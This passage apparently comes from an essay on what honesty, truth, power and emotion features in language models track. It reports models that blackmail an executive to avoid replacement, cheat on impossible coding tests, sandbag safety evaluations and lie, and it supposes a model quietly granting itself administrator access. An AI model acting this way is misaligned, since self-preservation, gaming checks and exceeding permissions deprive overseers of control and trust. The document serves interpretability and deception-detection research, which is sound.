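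In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller to guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. A supporter of teleosemantics can accept that a controller's internal reading represents the temperature of a furnace, since having content doesn't require understanding. But reference then becomes a modest achievement, which a language model could share with a thermostat.

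Checkable tasks help least with some of the features that interest researchers most. No program can test whether a character in a story is afraid. For a feature that concerns the model's own honesty, the reward would have to depend on whether the answer matches what the model encodes as true. Raters and software can evaluate only the answer, so they can reward it for being correct or for sounding sincere. A model that gives a correct answer by accident therefore earns the same reward as one whose correct answer matches what it encodes as true.

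## What honesty and truth features track

Researchers who want to study a model's own honesty have to examine its activations, not just its answers. They have found directions and features in these activations that they call "honesty", "truth" and "deception". Each of these could track a word, a topic, the honesty of a speaker in the text or the honesty of the model itself. Most of the experiments rule out that a feature or direction merely tracks a word more easily than they distinguish the speaker's honesty from the model's.

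### An honesty direction from two prompts

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) chose a concept first and then looked for a direction that fit it, whereas the directions a sparse autoencoder finds have to be labelled afterwards. To study honesty, they put each of a set of true statements about the world in two prompts. One told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a dishonest one. They recorded the activations at every token of the statement, so any difference within a pair came from the instruction.

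If *h*⁺ is an activation under the honest instruction and *h*⁻ is its partner under the dishonest one, each pair gives a difference of length 1:

*d* = (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) / ‖*h*⁺ − *h*⁻‖

The researchers then reverse the sign of every second difference, because principal component analysis would otherwise subtract what they all have in common. The analysis finds the direction *v* along which the resulting differences vary most. The honesty score of a new activation *h* is the projection *v*ᵀ*h*. On examples not used to find *v*, the score distinguished the two instructions more than 90 per cent of the time.

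Every statement was true, so *v* can't simply be a direction for truth, but this also means the "dishonest person" never said anything false. The instructions differed in a word and in the character they described, so *v* could track the word, the character, or a change in the model's own honesty.

The next tests contained no such instruction. Zou and colleagues asked a chatbot what it would tell its teacher after copying a friend's homework, and it said it would confess. When they asked what it would tell the police after killing someone, it said it would claim self-defence. The second answer scored as more dishonest, although neither exchange contained the word "honest". This is evidence against the feature tracking that word. It is weaker evidence that the feature tracks the model's own honesty, because the model was openly telling its user about a lie that the imagined killer would tell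 the police.

Another example suggests the direction also responds to the topic of lying. The model played a student who had thrown away the teacher's gradebook and could now report any grade. It reported the real one, a D−, and added that it might be tempting to "say that I did better". The detector flagged that phrase, even though the answer was honest. Zou and colleagues conclude that the detector responds to activity associated with lying, as well as to lies themselves. The detector also responded to hallucinations, where a model may state a falsehood without encoding the truth.

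In the steering experiments, subtracting *v* from the activations made the model claim that the world's highest mountain was in the United States, and adding *v* made it answer correctly even when the prompt told it to lie. A feature for the word or topic of honesty would have made the model talk about honesty instead. But *v* came from instructions to play an honest or a dishonest person, so subtracting it may have much the same effect as repeating the dishonest instruction. The assistant would then be playing a liar, so the result fits a feature for a speaker's honesty just as well as a feature for the model's own honesty.

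### An honesty feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues ran a similar test with a feature nobody had specified in advance. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a language model can't delete part of the conversation it is reading. When the researchers strengthened a feature labelled as representing openness and honesty, the model gave an accurate answer instead. In another test, they strengthened a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum, and the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.

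The honesty feature's effect goes beyond a word or a topic, but it isn't specific to honesty. Templeton and colleagues had first noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the model's reply. That feature activates most strongly on passages about people torn between two choices. Setting it to twice its maximum activation also made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it.

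It is also unclear whether the original reply was a lie. If the model encoded that the word was still available and said otherwise, it was lying. If it was only continuing the conversation as an obliging person would, its claim was false but didn't contradict anything it encoded as true. One way to find out would be to strengthen the honesty feature while the model answers questions it consistently gets wrong. A feature for the model's own honesty should not change those answers, because the model is already saying what it encodes as true. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

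### Truth without honesty

Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids asserting falsehoods and an honest model as one that asserts what it thinks is true. By these definitions, a passenger who misreads a timetable and repeats the wrong time is honest but not truthful. Researchers can therefore look for a truth feature without settling whether a model has beliefs or can lie.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Their title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, claims more than this, because a model, like a person, can read a false statement without lying.

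Burns and colleagues had avoided labels altogether in 2022 by relying on logic. They gave a model two versions of each question, one answered "yes" and the other "no". A probe assigned each version a probability of being true, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), and training reduced the following loss:

(*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no)))² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second term stops the probe from giving both versions a probability of 0.5. Zou and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models often encoded the true answer even when they produced an incorrect one. But a probe would also have zero loss if it tracked any other property that exactly one version of each pair has, such as being the answer most people would give.

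Negation exposed a further problem. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to recognise true statements failed on negated ones. Such a probe might correctly accept "Paris is the capital of France" and then also accept "Paris is not the capital of France". Bürger and colleagues explained the failure in 2024 by showing that models encode truth along two directions, one of which reverses for negated statements. In simplified form, the activation for a statement is

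*h* ≈ *c* + *t*(*g* + *n q*)

Here *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, *n* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, *c* is a constant vector, and *g* and *q* are the two directions. If all the training statements are affirmative, *n* is always 1, so a probe can learn the combined direction *g* + *q*. On a negated statement, leaving out the constant, its score is then

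*t*(*g* + *q*) · (*g* − *q*) = *t*(‖*g*‖² − ‖*q*‖²)

Suppose that *g* has length 1, *q* has length 2, and they are at right angles. A probe along *g* + *q* gives a true affirmative statement (*g* + *q*) a score of 5 and a true negated one (*g* − *q*) a score of −3, so it classifies the negated one as false. Training on both kinds of statement lets researchers recover *g*, which doesn't depend on negation. The model encoded truth more consistently than the first probes suggested, but the direction those probes found was mislabeled "truth".

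Truth is also easy to confuse with how likely a sentence is to appear in text. People write "the sky is blue" more often than "the sky is green", so a probe could separate true statements from false ones by tracking probability. Marks and Tegmark examined this possibility and proposed a simpler probe, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. This probe is less able to fit the quirks of one dataset.

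TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, helps to separate truth from probability because the popular answer is often wrong. The largest Llama 2 chat model gave the correct option the highest probability on 29.9 per cent of the questions that Zou and colleagues used. When they chose the option that scored highest on a truthfulness direction, accuracy was as high as 69.8 per cent, so the direction measures more than which answer the model is most likely to write. But part of the improvement came from a prompt that told the model to consider how truthful each answer was. Asking the model to rate the answers in words gave an accuracy of 59.2 per cent.

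The result is better evidence that a text-only model can distinguish what is commonly written from what is correct than that it lies. Zou and colleagues attribute much of the gap to dishonesty, arguing that the model knowingly gives answers that depart from its internal concept of truth. But a high probability for a misconception may only reflect how often people repeat it, and assigning a probability to a sentence isn't the same as asserting it.

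### From a truth feature to a belief

Calling a model dishonest requires something like a belief for its statement to contradict. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before researchers call it a belief:

- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right about matters on which the model had enough information.
- **Coherence.** It respects logical relations, so it doesn't endorse both a statement and its negation.
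- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it when producing output.

The first truth probes met the standard of accuracy on familiar statements but not the standard of coherence on negated ones. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the model uses what a probe finds. When Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is, the most accurate probe gave a direction that hardly changed the model's behaviour. The information was present in the model, but nothing suggested that the model used it in the form the probe had found.

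Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between the concepts active in a system, the propositions it represents, and its attitudes to those propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents a complete proposition, it could believe it, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

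The same distinctions apply to a deception feature. The label "deception" fits whether the feature is active because the model takes the user to be lying, because it is considering what would happen if someone lied, or because it has the goal of misleading the user. A truth probe comes closer to tracking a belief because it classifies whole statements, but it could still track what a typical reader would accept rather than what the model relies on.

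Chalmers thinks researchers can attribute generalised attitudes to a system without first deciding whether it has a mind. For example, we might attribute to a thermostat a model of the room's temperature and a goal. On this approach, a text-only language model could be honest or dishonest in a modest sense if it had a model of the facts and its assertions agreed or disagreed with that model of the facts. The hard part is finding a feature that tracks this agreement.

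### Probes for lies a model tells

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to detect deception by the model itself. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a text-only model from Meta. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested the probes on new situations in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression, which finds a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, best distinguished deceptive responses from unrelated text.

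The training data resembled that of Zou and colleagues. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes it as pairs of prompts, one encouraging honesty and the other deception, each followed by the same factual statement with its last five words cut off. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) points out that contrasting prompts may also change the style of the response, so a probe trained on such data can learn the style without learning anything about deception.

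Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in how the published code set the threshold for a positive result. After they corrected it, the detection rate for a set of role-playing scenarios fell to 73.2 per cent, which is still well above chance. The result is hard to interpret, though, because a model told to play someone who believes a falsehood might treat it as true while playing the role, in which case its statement wouldn't be a lie.

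Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie without any prompt telling them to. One model acted on a hidden belief that its user was female. When it translated a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested the belief on tasks outside the training data, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it or might only have learned to repeat it.

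The Apollo-style probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models that were only prompted to lie about facts. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.52 on the trained liars. A further test suggests that training did not cause this failure, because the probe also scored 0.5 on an ordinary model that a prompt had told to keep the user's gender secret. The probe failed on this kind of lie with or without the extra training.

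The probe still scored lies higher than honest answers about 75 per cent of the time on the trained liars, if we ignore the threshold. A different probe, which read the activation as the model answered "did you lie?", kept a balanced accuracy of 0.65. These probes may track something connected with the model's own deception, but too weakly to support a confident claim about what a model believes.

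Better tests risk being circular. Before testing a lie detector, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues solved this problem by using the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning also gave an advantage to a second language model, which read it to judge whether the first had lied and scored 0.82.

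### The same denial, true and false

One way to rule out style is to compare lies with honest answers that use exactly the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses that four models produced. In that part, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere.

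Of the 139 lies that Llama 3.3 70B told, 125 were denials of knowledge. A rule that flagged every such denial, without using the model's activations, ranked a lie above an honest response about 92 per cent of the time. Any direction that responded to phrases like "I don't know" would therefore seem to detect lying.

Al Zami and colleagues first tested *persona directions*. They had the models play deceptive and honest roles, averaged the activations for each role, and subtracted the honest roles' average from the deceptive roles' average. They then kept only the replies that read "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. At Llama's middle layer, none of the persona directions they tried separated the lies from the honest replies better than random directions did. On most of the other models, the main persona directions did little or no better than random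 ones, although one clearly beat chance on Mistral's model.

This suggests that the directions tracked the words of a denial, or the sort of character who would say them, more than the model's own honesty. Studying the roles a model plays might also fail to reveal its deception. Al Zami and colleagues mention that a model could deceive its user by playing an ignorant character. Because the character sincerely doesn't know the answer, a feature for the speaker's honesty could stay high even though the model knows it.

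Their second method is based on knowledge instead of roles. They took 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question, they inserted the same denial as the model's reply and recorded the activations. The difference between the average activations for the two sets is a *knowledge direction*. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

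This is the closest any of these studies comes to isolating something inside the model that the wording of its reply doesn't reveal. The comparison is imperfect because the questions still differ. A program that saw only the text could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent in a second, more closely matched set.

The knowledge direction presumably can't identify a lie by itself, because it would also be active when the model truthfully says it knows the answer. A lie depends on both what the model encodes and what it outputs. Al Zami and colleagues added the score on the knowledge direction to the score on a persona direction, and this sum ranked lies better than a conventional probe at the same depth on all four models, although both were close to chance on one of them. A model could therefore contain the information needed to identify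 its lies without having a single feature for its own honesty.

### Deception features and claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used deception features to interpret what a model said about itself. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus in a continuous loop, then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" While the model answered, they strengthened or suppressed sparse autoencoder features whose labels concerned deception or role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods".

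The model nearly always said it was conscious when the features were suppressed, and rarely did when they were strengthened. If the labels are right, the model is more likely to claim experience when it is being less deceptive, which makes its usual denials look insincere. Berg and colleagues say their findings are not direct evidence of consciousness, but they present the experiment as a way to tell whether such claims are only role-play.

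This interpretation depends on the feature labels, and other interpretations fit the same results. One feature is labeled "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". Developers train most chatbots to deny being conscious, so that denial is part of the character the assistant usually plays. Suppressing a role-play feature might weaken both the character and its denials, whatever the model encodes about consciousness. The features might instead track guardedness, which would make a speaker less willing to claim anything unusual.

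Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to TruthfulQA to see whether the features affect honesty in general. A higher score would show that the features influence more than talk about consciousness. But a feature that made the assistant repeat common beliefs would also lower its score on questions about misconceptions, even if the assistant had no intention to deceive.

A useful control would ask the model other yes-or-no questions about itself under the same steering, such as whether it has a body or was born in Norway. If suppressing the features also produced "yes" to these, the effect would have little to do with sincerity. Such controls are especially important for Llama 3.3 70B because its answers about itself are unreliable even without steering. Cooney and colleagues found that the unmodified model said it had a hidden objective, and that it falsely confessed to each of four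 trained behaviours on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions.

Chalmers's distinction applies here too. Suppressing the concept of deception doesn't show that the model previously held the proposition "I am conscious" and was hiding it. Showing this would require separate evidence that the model encodes the proposition as true and uses it elsewhere.

### A test with eight cases

A better test would independently vary who makes a statement, whether it is true, and whether the speaker believes it. Fiction can supply all four combinations of truth and belief for a character. Suppose a museum in a story closes at five, and Ana tells a tourist when it closes. She may have read the sign correctly or misread it, and she may say what she believes or lie. If she misread the sign and lies, she may happen to give the correct time.

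The model's own four cases need a different method, because a prompt that asks for a lie would reveal the lie in the text. Researchers could train a model to contradict its usual answers on certain subjects, then ask it yes-or-no questions that it would otherwise consistently get right or wrong. Contradicting a wrong answer produces a true but insincere statement. The table shows how three possible features should respond. "Level" means a feature responds the same way in all four cases for that speaker.

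| Speaker | Says what it believes | Statement is true | What the model takes to be true | Honesty shown in the text | The model's own honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Yes | Yes | High | High | Level |
| Character | Yes | No | Low | High | Level |
| Character | No | Yes | High | Low | Level |
| Character | No | No | Low | Low | Level |
| Model | Yes | Yes | High | Level | High |
| Model | Yes | No | High | Level | High |
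| Model | No | Yes | Low | Level | Low |
| Model | No | No | Low | Level | Low |

In the model's four cases, a feature for what the model takes to be true behaves exactly like a feature for the model's own honesty, so tests that use only the model's answers can't separate the two, however many lies they include. The cases with Ana can separate them because the story gives the model the museum's closing time, and only the truth feature should respond to whether Ana gets it right.

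A test also needs sincere mistakes and insincere truths. Without them, every honest statement is true and every lie is false, so a feature that tracks what the model takes to be true would look the same as one that tracks Ana's honesty. The identically worded denials have this limitation, because "I do not know the answer" is true whenever the model says it sincerely.

Half of the passages for each case should mention honesty and half should not, to rule out the possibility that the feature tracks the word or the topic. Steering can then test the remaining candidates, because strengthening a feature for the model's own honesty should not affect Ana's lies.

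The researchers would also have to confirm, without using the feature they are testing, that the model still holds the beliefs its statements contradict. The French translation is a good pattern to follow. Suppose the model has learned to deny that a bridge is closed. If it still plans a route around the bridge when asked for directions, its denial conflicts with the information it uses to plan the route.

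## What power and emotion features track

People can point to the Golden Gate Bridge, so it is the obvious candidate for what a Golden Gate Bridge feature refers to. They can also point to a king, or to a man running from a bear, but the king's power and the man's fear are not separate objects. If features for power and fear refer to anything, something other than pointing has to connect them to it.

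### How "power" refers

One answer is that "power" refers to a relation between agents. On a common definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

power of A over B = *P*(B does *x* | A asks) − *P*(B does *x* | A doesn't ask)

If a tenant has a 90 per cent chance of moving out when the landlord asks and a 10 per cent chance otherwise, the landlord's power over the tenant in this matter is 0.8. Nobody can see this power, but it is a fact about the two people that affects what happens to them and what others write about them. A feature that refers to this relation should track who can make whom do what. Suppose a minister has left her keys at home, and a caretaker is deciding whether to let her into the ministry. The feature should be more active for the caretaker. If it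 is more active for the minister, it is probably tracking rank.

Another answer is that power is a social kind, which exists because people treat it as existing, like money or the office of president. The minister can sign a treaty only because other officials accept her signature. Constitutions, court orders and letters of appointment help to create the powers they describe, whereas a description of a bridge doesn't help to build it. A text-only model may have trained on copies of such documents, which would give it a more direct causal connection to official powers than to bridges. That connection alone doesn't give any of the model's features the function of tracking those powers.

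On the third account, "power" gets its meaning from its role in inference, as Piantadosi and Hill argue "postage stamp" does. If someone has power over a group, its members will probably obey her, others may blame her for what the group does, and rivals may want to replace her. To represent power, a feature would need the right connections to features for obedience, blame and rivalry. Strengthening it for one character in a story should change whose orders the others follow. A model could meet these conditions without referring to power in any actual society.

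### Power as a topic and power as a goal

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that they labelled "influence / manipulation", "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength" and "secrecy or discreetness". The passages that activate these features most strongly are mainly about people and companies rather than machines. The treacherous turns feature activates on passages about a buyer that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete, and about a prosecutor who can go back on his word after a defendant confesses. The biding time feature activates on a passage about a man who stayed silent for nearly ten years.

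The takeover and the prosecutor share little vocabulary, so the treacherous turns feature seems to track a pattern of betrayal rather than a word. A related feature for software backdoors also activates on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Because Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, these examples can't show whether a text-only model would group things the same way.

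These features also don't show that the model seeks power. Templeton and colleagues think their existence alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is, because the training text contains many stories of betrayals and killer robots, and a model needs some way to process them. The researchers consider it more informative to study when the features activate, though even that can have an innocent explanation. For example, features for destructive AI activated when they asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, but they suggest that the model might use such a feature while explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

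Steering has a similar limit. Holding the secrecy feature at five times its maximum activation made the model plan to lie, but this is little evidence of how often the model is secretive without steering.

Zou and colleagues distinguish topics from behaviour in their method, treating truth and emotion as *concepts* and lying and power-seeking as *functions*. For a concept, they ask the model to rate how much of it a passage contains. For a function, they use paired prompts, as in the honesty experiment, where only one prompt in each pair calls for the behaviour. A power-seeking direction should therefore be more closely related to seeking power than to reading about it, but like the honesty direction, it could track the instruction or the character.

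They also tested power in text-based games, where a model has to choose actions instead of describing them. If steering changes the model's choices, that is better evidence about a disposition than a change in what it writes about power. But the direction may affect only the kind of character the model plays in a game, rather than its choices in general.

A model asked to tidy up the access permissions on a company's server might be able to quietly make itself an administrator. To link a feature to a disposition to seek power, researchers would need to show that the feature's activation predicts when the model does this, even if nothing in the prompt mentions power. Weakening the feature by an ordinary amount should make the model do this less often without making it worse at the rest of the job. The feature should also be less active when the model summarises a news report about a coup,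 because a feature for the topic of power would be most active there.

If the disposition is tacit, like the chess program's reason for its move, checking only the features labelled "power" would miss it.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers have run some of these tests for emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who felt the emotion. They instructed the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms.

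The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion *e* is

*v*(*e*) = average over stories about *e* − average over all the emotions

The stories for each emotion covered the same 100 topics, so subtracting the overall average removes the topics along with whatever else the stories have in common. The researchers then removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues. Most of their results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

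The ban on emotion words makes it unlikely that the vectors track only those words. But stories about fear contain more trembling hands and dark corridors than other stories, so a vector could track these descriptions. One test avoids such descriptions by changing only one digit in a user's message. The user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous 8,000-milligram dose. The difference was largest just before the model's reply.

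This is good evidence that the vector responds to what the message means. It also makes the label less clear, because nobody in the message is terrified. The vector could track danger, the fear a well-informed person would feel, or the alarm a suitable reply would express.

The vectors' arrangement resembles human judgments. The direction along which they vary most correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second correlates at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is. These figures cover the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier study of people. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the match surprising and expect that a simple model of word meanings might show something similar. So the match doesn't show whether the vectors track emotions or the way people write about them.

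### Whose emotion a vector tracks

A vector labelled "afraid" could track fear in the user, the Assistant that the model plays, or someone in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues separated the first two using messages that call for a reply in a different mood from the user's, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. Activations at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with those just before the reply. Activations just before the reply predicted the emotions in the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than those at the end of the message did (0.59).

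The same vectors also track the emotions of third parties. The researchers wrote 16 texts in which one person felt one emotion and a second person felt another. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

In dialogues, one set of vectors represents the emotion of whoever is speaking, and a second set, nearly at right angles to the first, represents the emotion of the other speaker. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" changed both sets little, so neither is specific to the Assistant.

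Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state, one that would stay active while a speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. They trained a classifier on such dialogues, and it identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated its directions most strongly had little emotional content, which suggests that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers conclude that the main vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text that comes next. The model may retrieve a character's earlier emotions when they become relevant instead of keeping them active.

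Similarly, the adjective "afraid" stands for the same property in "Ana is afraid" and "the dog is afraid", and the rest of the sentence determines who has it. A vector could likewise stand for fear without specifying whose fear it is. If it activated during the Assistant's reply, that would show that the model is applying the concept of fear to the Assistant, not that the model is afraid.

### Steering with desperation and calm

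Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour with a scenario in which the Assistant works for a company that is about to replace it and learns from emails that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, the program had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast, and the model could cheat with a shortcut that works only for evenly spaced numbers.

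The table gives the results for steering at 5 per cent of the typical size of an activation.

| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The effect on cheating held across seven programming tasks. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent as the researchers moved the "desperate" vector from twice this strength in the negative direction to the same amount in the positive direction.

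Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, so these effects don't come from unpleasant emotions in general. They also don't require emotional language, since the model's text showed no sign of emotion in the example of cheating under added desperation. If the vector only promoted words like "desperate", it should have changed the wording and not the choice of solution.

The vector also tracks blackmail without steering. The researchers ran six versions of the scenario fifty times each, and versions with higher "desperate" activation in the prompt tended to produce more blackmail. This resembles the link between a feature and a disposition that was needed in the server permissions example. The Assistant uses blackmail here to keep its position, but the vector that influences the choice is labelled "desperate", not "power".

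"Desperate" may still be the wrong label. The words that the vector makes more likely include "urgent" and "bankrupt", and a countdown to shutdown is urgent as well as desperate. A story about a baker who has two hours to finish a wedding cake and is sure she will manage could test which label fits. The vector should be active on this story if it tracks urgency, but not if it tracks desperation.

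Steering could also work by changing the character the model plays. Adding a desperation vector may turn the Assistant into the sort of person who commits blackmail in novels. Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept this description but argue that the vectors still matter, because the model does all its work as the Assistant, and whatever shapes that character shapes what the model does.

### Emotion concepts without felt emotions

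Sofroniew and colleagues use the term *functional emotions* for behaviour that resembles a person's behaviour under an emotion and that depends on the model's representation of that emotion. They say this does not imply subjective experience, and they leave open whether an AI system could have it. They also point to differences from human emotions. The model has no heartbeat or hormones, and the same vectors apply to every character. The vectors also mostly follow the text at hand, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad through the next cheerful sentence. The paper does not claim that emotions have a special status inside the model, which presumably also represents hunger and soreness.

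"Fear" can mean the feeling, the changes in the body, or whatever makes people flee and hide. If it means the last of these, it is easier to see how a feature in a model without a body could refer to the same thing. If it means the feeling, a feature could still be about it, as a historian can write about a battle without having fought in one.

The vectors' activations were similar before and after the training that turned the model into an assistant, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The researchers infer that the model acquired most of these representations while learning to predict human writing. According to teleosemantics, the vectors' first function would then be to track the emotions of people and characters, or the text that follows from them. Later training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic"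 less active. The vectors might thereby have gained a second function of guiding the Assistant, as feathers gained a second function when animals began to fly. The change in activation is only weak evidence of this, since it doesn't show that the vectors helped the model get reward.

### A smaller test in a text-only model

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts images, so its emotion vectors may come partly from pictures of faces. An independent researcher tried a similar analysis on Gemma 3 1B, which takes only text, using 24 stories about 12 emotions. The main direction of variation among the average activations for the 12 emotions separated "happy" from "sad" and accounted for 36 per cent of the variance. The second separated "excited" from "calm" and accounted for 19 per cent. This agrees with the result for Sonnet 4.5 and suggests that a model can learn this arrangement of emotions without images,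 although Gemma may have picked up some of it from the model it was distilled from.

The rest of the replication is less convincing. Each emotion had two stories, so its direction may reflect what happened in them rather than the emotion. The researcher also trained a sparse autoencoder and reported that the features exclusive to each emotion didn't overlap, but features chosen for being exclusive can't overlap. Across all features, the emotions looked nearly identical, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.99.

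The steering test mainly measured whether adding a direction to the activations moved them along that direction. Removing the pleasantness direction even raised measured pleasantness more than adding it did. Nobody tested whether these directions change a model's choices, as the "desperate" direction does in Sonnet 4.5. The replication therefore supports the claim about how the directions are arranged but adds little to the claim about how they affect behaviour.

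### Listing properties and rating words

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared people and models on abstract words more generally. In the first of two experiments, 21 models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 nouns. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories. For "sympathy", for example, "hug" counts as sensory or motor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association. The researchers tested whether the models gave each kind of answer to the same words as people did.

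No model's answers had a correlation with people's above about 0.37, while the expected correlation between two groups of people is about 0.97. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few internal states. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave a similar result. In a third task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate a word to emotion. The best model's correlation with people was 0.76. The paper gives the ceiling for this task as about 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the best model falls short by about 0.13 or 0.02, depending on which figure is right.

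Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when a question names them but don't draw on them as people do when answering freely. The gap in the listing task is probably smaller than it looks, partly because the people in the first experiment responded to German words and the models to English translations. The language difference can't explain the whole gap, because the second experiment used English and found a similar one. Abstractness can't explain all of it either, because the models also fell well short of people on concrete words, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.53.

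The ceiling also compares whole panels of people, whose individual quirks average out. If *r*(1) is the reliability of one person's answers, a standard formula gives the reliability of a panel of *N* people:

*r*(*N*) = *N r*(1) / (1 + (*N* − 1) *r*(1))

In the second experiment, about 30 people described each word, and the ceiling was 0.91. That ceiling implies an *r*(1) of about 0.25, so one person's answers would correlate with a panel's average at about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48. The best model in that experiment scored 0.36, which is much closer to the figure for a single person than to the figure for a panel. The comparison is rough, and it somewhat overstates the models' performance because each one answered ten times.

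Only some of the 21 models accept images. The table compares two pairs of models from the Qwen3 family and adds three other models. "VL" marks the Qwen3 versions that accept images.

| Model | Inputs | First listing task | Second listing task | Rating task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Text | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Text and images | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | Text | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
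| Qwen3-VL 8B | Text and images | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Text | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Text and images | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text and images | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

In both Qwen3 pairs, the version with images did no better on any of the tasks. The versions in each pair may differ in other ways, but nothing here suggests that images bring a model's use of abstract words closer to people's.

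These results bear on reference only indirectly. A judge and a burglar may list very different things for "justice" and still refer to the same thing, so externalists about reference can accept the gap. The gap matters more if a word's meaning is its role in thought, since the lists show part of that role. Even then, the rating task suggests that the models have many of the connections.

Chlapanis and colleagues also searched for matching features in Gemma 3 4B and 12B, both of which accept images. They wrote riddles whose answers were nouns with a strong sensory, emotional or social character, along with abstract nouns for comparison, and recorded which autoencoder features were active just before the missing word. They compared these features with people's ratings of the 751 nouns. On most scales, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings. When they held a "social"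 feature in the 4B model at a high value, the share of social properties in the model's lists rose by 14.7 percentage points.

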